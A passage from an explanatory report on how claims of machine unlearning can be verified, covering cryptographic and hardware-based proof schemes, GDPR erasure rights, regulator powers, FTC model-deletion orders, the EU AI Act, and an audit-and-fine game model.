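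The edit reduced accuracy on the forget set from 89.5% to 50.2%, close to the 50.1% that retraining gave. A membership test's score also fell, from 54.0 to 50.2, where 50 means guessing. This is weak evidence, because the test did little better than guessing on the original model. On OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, accuracy on the forget set fell from 65.3% to 61.8%, compared with 61.5% after retraining. The two-hour proving time is for the image classifier only.

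The proof also goes to the company, so it doesn't help a person whose data the company itself used. That person would need separate evidence that the company had listed the right weights.

| Design | What the proof covers | Who checks it | What the checker must trust | Largest test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Every training and unlearning update, and the record's absence | Users or their auditor | The cryptography | 554 records (linear regression); four hidden neurons (100 records) | 13 min 36 s and 24 min 16 s to prove training |
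| Weng and colleagues | Retraining of the affected parts, and later predictions | The data's owner or an auditor | Intel's hardware and the enclave's code | 56,073 records; two-layer network | About 3 MB of extra storage |
| *zkUnlearner* | Retraining with deleted records masked | Data owners | The cryptography and an honest one-time setup | One step on 50 records; four hidden neurons | 0.94 s to prove, 0.2 s to check |
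| Maheri and colleagues | The prescribed edit to the weights | The company that supplied the model | The cryptography and an earlier commitment to the device's model | ViT-B/16; forget set of 33,600 images | 2 h to prove, 10 min to check, 400 MB proof |

### Certified algorithms need proofs too

As Eisenhofer and colleagues point out, a certificate is no proof that the provider ran the certified algorithm.

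Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, in *VeriDP*, show what the missing proof could look like for differentially private training. Differential privacy uses the same kind of (ε, δ) bound to limit how far a model can differ from one trained on a dataset that differs in one person's record. A provider that trains this way has therefore bounded each record's influence before anyone asks for a deletion, although the bound becomes looser when many people ask. At each step, the provider shrinks any gradient g whose length exceeds a limit C, and adds random noise to the average:

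clipped g = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

new weights = old weights − η × (average of the clipped gradients + noise).

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is a published setting. Clipping and noise both tend to make the model less accurate, so a provider has a motive to skip them, or to train with many random seeds and keep the most favourable result.

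For every training step, the proof shows that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the provider clipped and averaged the gradients correctly, and that the noise came from the prescribed seed. Each step's proof also incorporates the previous one, so the verifier checks a single 3–4 KB proof in 2–5 milliseconds, however long the training lasted. The provider's work grows with the number of records.

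The seed is the weakest part of this design. It combines a secret number k, to which the provider commits, with a hash of that commitment and details of the training step. The provider cannot change k after committing to it, but it could privately try many values beforehand and choose one that produces favourable noise. The (ε, δ) bound would then no longer hold. To prevent this, Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest logging the commitment publicly before training starts and mixing in randomness from an outside source.

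### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only what the provider committed to, so the provider could train another model on uncommitted data and offer no proof about it. The starting weights could also come from a model that had already trained on the deleted record. This is possible in VeriDP because the provider commits to the starting weights but has to show only that they meet declared constraints, such as their number and range. Eisenhofer and colleagues prevent this by requiring proof that an agreed program produced the starting weights. A provider that fine-tunes an existing model would then need a proof for that model's training too.

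Near-duplicates are harder to deal with because changing one pixel of an image gives it a completely different hash. Proving that a record is absent therefore does not rule out an altered copy. A provider could also add the identical record again under a fake user's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a public log of additions could expose this, but an honest user might hold the same data, and they leave the problem unsolved. *zkUnlearner* requires the provider to prove whether the gradient of any record in a batch is within a set distance of the deleted record's gradient. This flags near-duplicates but does not settle what to do about them. Deleting them could infringe their owners' rights, and a malicious user could exploit a rule requiring their deletion to get other people's data removed.

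The provider might also unlearn on one copy of the model and serve customers with another. Weng and colleagues designed their scheme to address this. The enclave signs each prediction together with the hash of the model that made it, and a second enclave can monitor the signatures. Without such hardware, the provider would need a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. That would take a lot of computation, since Maheri and colleagues say a typical proof of a single prediction takes more computation to generate than their unlearning proof.

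Spot checks would take less computation than proving every answer. Suppose the provider uses the old model for 10% of its answers, and the verifier demands proofs for 30 answers picked at random after the provider has given them. The chance of catching at least one answer from the old model is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But this only covers the service that the verifier is checking, and the provider could use the old model elsewhere.

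None of the four designs in the table stops the provider from keeping the old model. A proof that a computation took place cannot show that no other copy of its inputs exists. Weng and colleagues exclude copied data and models from the scope of their scheme. Maheri and colleagues accept that an old version may remain on the device, so they require every later prediction to come from the committed model.

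### Keeping the data encrypted throughout

Balbás, Fiore and colleagues argue in *FHorgEt* (2026) that a definition of secure unlearning should require the data to stay confidential during training, prediction and unlearning. In their system, a group of servers carries out all three using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several servers compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. A server can still copy what it stores, but the copy is encrypted and the server cannot decrypt it alone.

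Using several servers replaces trust in one provider with trust that the servers will not all collude. The basic version is secure if at least one server is honest and the others follow the protocol, even if those others try to learn what they can from it. Balbás and colleagues say that standard techniques can extend it to servers that break the protocol. They also report that unlearning adds no significant overhead compared with training under homomorphic encryption, but such training is already far slower than ordinary training. The protection has to be in place before the data arrives, because a provider that has already handled the data unencrypted may have kept a copy.

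## What regulators can require and check

Most of the checks described so far need access that a provider can refuse to give ordinary users, but a regulator can demand it by law. How much this helps depends on whether the regulator has a reliable test to run and on what the law requires a provider to do to a trained model, which is still in dispute.

### The right to erasure and trained models

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person demand erasure of their personal data on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or the data no longer being needed. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, can refuse under five exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal claims. It normally has one month to respond. For a model, the controller is usually the provider, but it can be a company that adapts or hosts someone else's model.

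Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention trained models. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the resulting dispute. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and the GDPR applies to a model that contains personal data. The legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues conclude that a person can demand full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee. The French authority, CNIL, says retraining costs so much that a controller may in principle refuse.

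CNIL's guidance gives controllers a second way to refuse a request. Because a model may not have memorised a particular record, the controller has to work out what the model itself holds about the person. CNIL considers this impossible in most cases today, so a controller could decline the request by showing that it cannot identify the person in its model. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading would create a dangerous loophole. A provider that successfully refuses on this ground never has to claim that it unlearned anything, so a verifier has no claim to test.

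Some practitioners prefer to leave the current model unchanged and exclude the record from every future training run. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that a company can guarantee this and an auditor can check it today, whereas unlearning is not yet verifiable enough to rely on for compliance. The claim about auditors is optimistic if they see only a training log, because a provider can forge one. The person's data also continues to influence the current model for as long as the provider uses that model.

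### What a data protection authority can demand

Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority order a controller to hand over information, carry out audits, and enter premises to inspect equipment. These powers seem broad enough to cover weights, training logs, the forget set and the unlearning code. The authority can also order erasure, ban the processing, or order the controller to bring it into compliance in a specified way, which might include providing cryptographic proofs of future training. But the authority cannot obtain a log that the controller never kept, or a commitment that the controller did not make before training.

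The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. So in principle, an authority can ask for evidence that the data is gone instead of having to prove that it is still there, but deciding what evidence to accept is difficult.

The most direct official discussion of erasure from trained models is Shrishak's *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report that the EDPB commissioned and published in January 2025. Shrishak argues that erasure requires deleting both the training record and its influence on the model, and regards retraining without the record as the effective way to do this. Retraining is possible only if the developer still has the training data.

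In the report's short section on verifying approximate unlearning, Shrishak calls membership tests unreliable because they may fail to detect training data in a well-built model even before unlearning. Shrishak also repeats Thudi and colleagues' objection to judging unlearning by the weights, but does not propose another test. The views in the report are Shrishak's and not necessarily the Board's.

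Grasshoff and colleagues similarly concluded in 2026 that controllers who use approximate methods have to verify the result but have no standard way to do so. Thudi and colleagues recommend examining the procedure instead, which an authority could do because it can demand the code and records that ordinary users never see.

### How authorities have checked erasure

The EDPB's largest recent exercise on Article 17 relied mainly on a questionnaire. Its report, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), says that 32 authorities took part during 2025 and contacted 7,943 controllers, of which 764 responded. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while the other 23 began with fact-finding. Some authorities asked for internal documents, and a few let controllers answer anonymously. An exercise like this can show whether an organisation has a procedure for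 deletion requests, but not whether a model still contains traces of someone's data.

The authorities identified seven recurring problems: missing procedures, poor staff training, inadequate information for the public, misuse of the exceptions, unclear retention periods, the handling of backups and weak anonymisation. None is specific to AI models. The enforcement cases in the main text also concern ordinary records, such as a parking company's customer data, an insurance quotation and posts on an internet forum. None of them involved a technical test of an unlearning claim.

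Two of the problems have close counterparts in machine learning. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups, which some controllers left untouched until newer ones overwrote them. A provider may likewise keep earlier checkpoints of a model and later restore one that still contains the deleted data. Several authorities found that controllers who claimed to have anonymised data had only masked part of it. Filtering a model's outputs without changing its weights is similar, and does not count as unlearning.

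The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and lists software that automatically generates proof of deletion as good practice. Such a record can be strong evidence that a database entry was deleted, because an inspector can search for the entry. A record for a model would show that an unlearning program ran, but an inspector has no equivalent search to confirm the result.

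Enforcement also depends heavily on complaints. Several authorities told the Board that they often use their corrective powers in response to individual complaints, and an authority may close the case if the controller complies during the investigation. Someone whose photograph trained a model usually can't see that the company has ignored their request, as they could if the photograph were still on a website.

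The person may not know which models to complain about. Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for models that other companies derive from an earlier one without disclosing enough for them to be traced. If the original model contains personal data, the derived models may contain it too. A controller must tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but companies often know little about others more than one step away in the supply chain. An authority could therefore confirm that one provider had unlearned a record while other companies were still using copies of the old model.

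### Deleting the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission has avoided having to measure what remains in a model by ordering companies to delete the model. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The Commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The order required the company to delete those photos, along with facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos. In 2022, the Commission obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data that its Kurbo app had collected from children.

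Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Whoever signed a false statement could be prosecuted, which gave the company a reason to comply. But the statement is the company's own account and does not rule out a hidden copy.

Deleting a whole model is easier to specify and harder to dispute than unlearning within one. Unlearning is meant to keep the model in use, so the verifier has to judge how much influence a particular record had and whether an approximate method removed enough of it. Deletion avoids those questions, but it also destroys everything the model learned from lawfully obtained data. That may be reasonable when a company built a model on data it should never have used. It is much harder to justify in response to one person's request to a provider whose training was otherwise lawful.

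Shrishak describes a compromise for models trained with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on the model. When someone requests deletion, the provider immediately deletes their record from its stored data but keeps the model until enough requests have accumulated, then retires it and trains a new one. An authority could check the retirement schedule more easily than the effect of each request, although the deleted records would still have a small influence on the old model until it is retired.

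### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can request access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

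The Commission can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its duties under the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. These powers do not extend to erasure requests, since the Act gives individuals no right to have their data removed from a model. That right comes from the GDPR, which data protection authorities enforce.

Unlearning may nevertheless help companies meet other duties under the Act. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, identify six possible uses:

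| Purpose | How to judge success | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Improving accuracy | The model's accuracy | Finding the faulty data |
| Reducing bias | Differences in performance between groups, or biased outputs | Unlearning cannot supply missing data |
| Resisting attacks that expose confidential data | Whether the attacks still work | New attacks may succeed |
| Repairing deliberately corrupted training data | Whether the harmful effects disappear | Finding all the corrupted records |
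| Preventing other harmful outputs | Tests of the specific behaviour | The model may reconstruct harmful knowledge from other data |
| Preventing copyright infringement in outputs | Similarity to protected works | Telling copying apart from generalisation |

In most of these cases, a regulator can test the behaviour that matters without checking whether a particular record still influences the model. For example, if a company unlearns mislabelled medical images to make a diagnostic model more accurate, the regulator can measure the model's accuracy. Marino and colleagues say this use of unlearning should not need a privacy guarantee. An erasure request is harder to check because the model may behave acceptably and still retain the person's data.

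In copyright disputes, whether a provider has unlearned a work and whether it has broken the law are separate questions. As in the Harry Potter example, a retrained model might still produce a recognisable Spider-Man from other data, so an infringing output does not prove that the provider skipped the unlearning. Successful unlearning would not necessarily resolve the legal dispute either. Marino and colleagues assume that training on a work whose owner has opted out is already a violation, and that removing the work later does not cure it.

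*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* supports unlearning as a compliance tool but acknowledges that, for large models, researchers usually check it with substitutes such as accuracy and membership tests. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, refers to unlearning's potential "(or, in many cases, lack thereof)" for helping companies comply with the EU's AI Act. That qualification matters most where a regulator has to verify the removal itself.

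### How large a fine has to be

The less often a regulator detects violations, the larger the fine must be to deter them. Suppose a regulator inspects 10% of providers and its test detects a failure to unlearn 60% of the time. A provider that ignores a request then faces a 6% chance of a fine. If the provider cares only about money, the fine must exceed about 17 times (1/0.06) what it saves by not complying to deter it.

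For a saving of €2 million, the fine would have to exceed about €33 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so only a company with a turnover above about €830 million could face a fine that large. Actual fines can be far smaller. The EDPB's erasure report cites one of €6,000 and another that was €70,000 after an appeal.

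In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model this reasoning as a game between a provider and an auditor. The provider chooses ε, the bound from certified unlearning. A smaller ε means more thorough removal but a less accurate model, and the loss of accuracy grows quickly with the share of the training data to be removed. The auditor chooses how many inspections, m, to pay for. If the provider fails any inspection, it pays a fine and must unlearn to a required standard.

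The auditor's power to detect non-compliance comes from the definition of certified unlearning. If a false alarm means accusing a provider whose model never used the data, every test must satisfy

probability of missing a violation ≥ (1 − δ − probability of a false alarm) × e^(−ε).

Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor has the best possible test, which misses no more violations than this limit requires, and that inspections are independent. For most of their analysis, they also set the term in brackets to 1. The probability that at least one of m inspections detects a violation is then

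1 − e^(−mε).

With ε = 0.1, one inspection has about a 10% chance of success and ten have a 63% chance.

In this model, raising fines or adding inspections improves compliance, but each increase helps less than the last. When fines are high and the provider must remove a large share of its data, the auditor can save money by inspecting less as deletion requests increase, because the provider unlearns less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. In a simulation where the fine was 20 times the cost of an inspection, the auditor could start inspecting less once deletions exceeded 4.5% of the training data.

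Lin and colleagues also find that an auditor always does better by announcing the number of inspections in advance, when compliance and revenue from fines are counted together. If the auditor gives enough weight to revenue, it announces fewer inspections and the provider unlearns less thoroughly.

However, the detection formula allows detection rates that are too high. Lin and colleagues state that when δ = 0, a test's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, but the formula omits this cap. With ε = 1 and a 5% false positive rate, the cap is about 14% per inspection, whereas the limit they use would allow 65%. In the earlier example, lowering the detection rate from 60% to 14% raises the fine needed from about 17 to more than 70 times the saving.

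The formula also treats any ε above zero as a detectable violation. In the simulations, the required standard is ε = 0.1, but a provider that met it exactly would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of ten inspections. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests on the same model may share errors, which would make extra inspections less useful than the formula implies.

In their experiments, they trained a classifier with 7,850 weights on 1,000 handwritten digits to check how its error changed with ε, then used the result to simulate the game. They did not test how well an auditor could detect violations. The general point about deterrence holds without the detection formula, but the advice to inspect less as requests increase depends on that formula. Before following this advice, an authority would need to measure how often its test detects a provider that kept the data and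 how often it wrongly flags one that did not.
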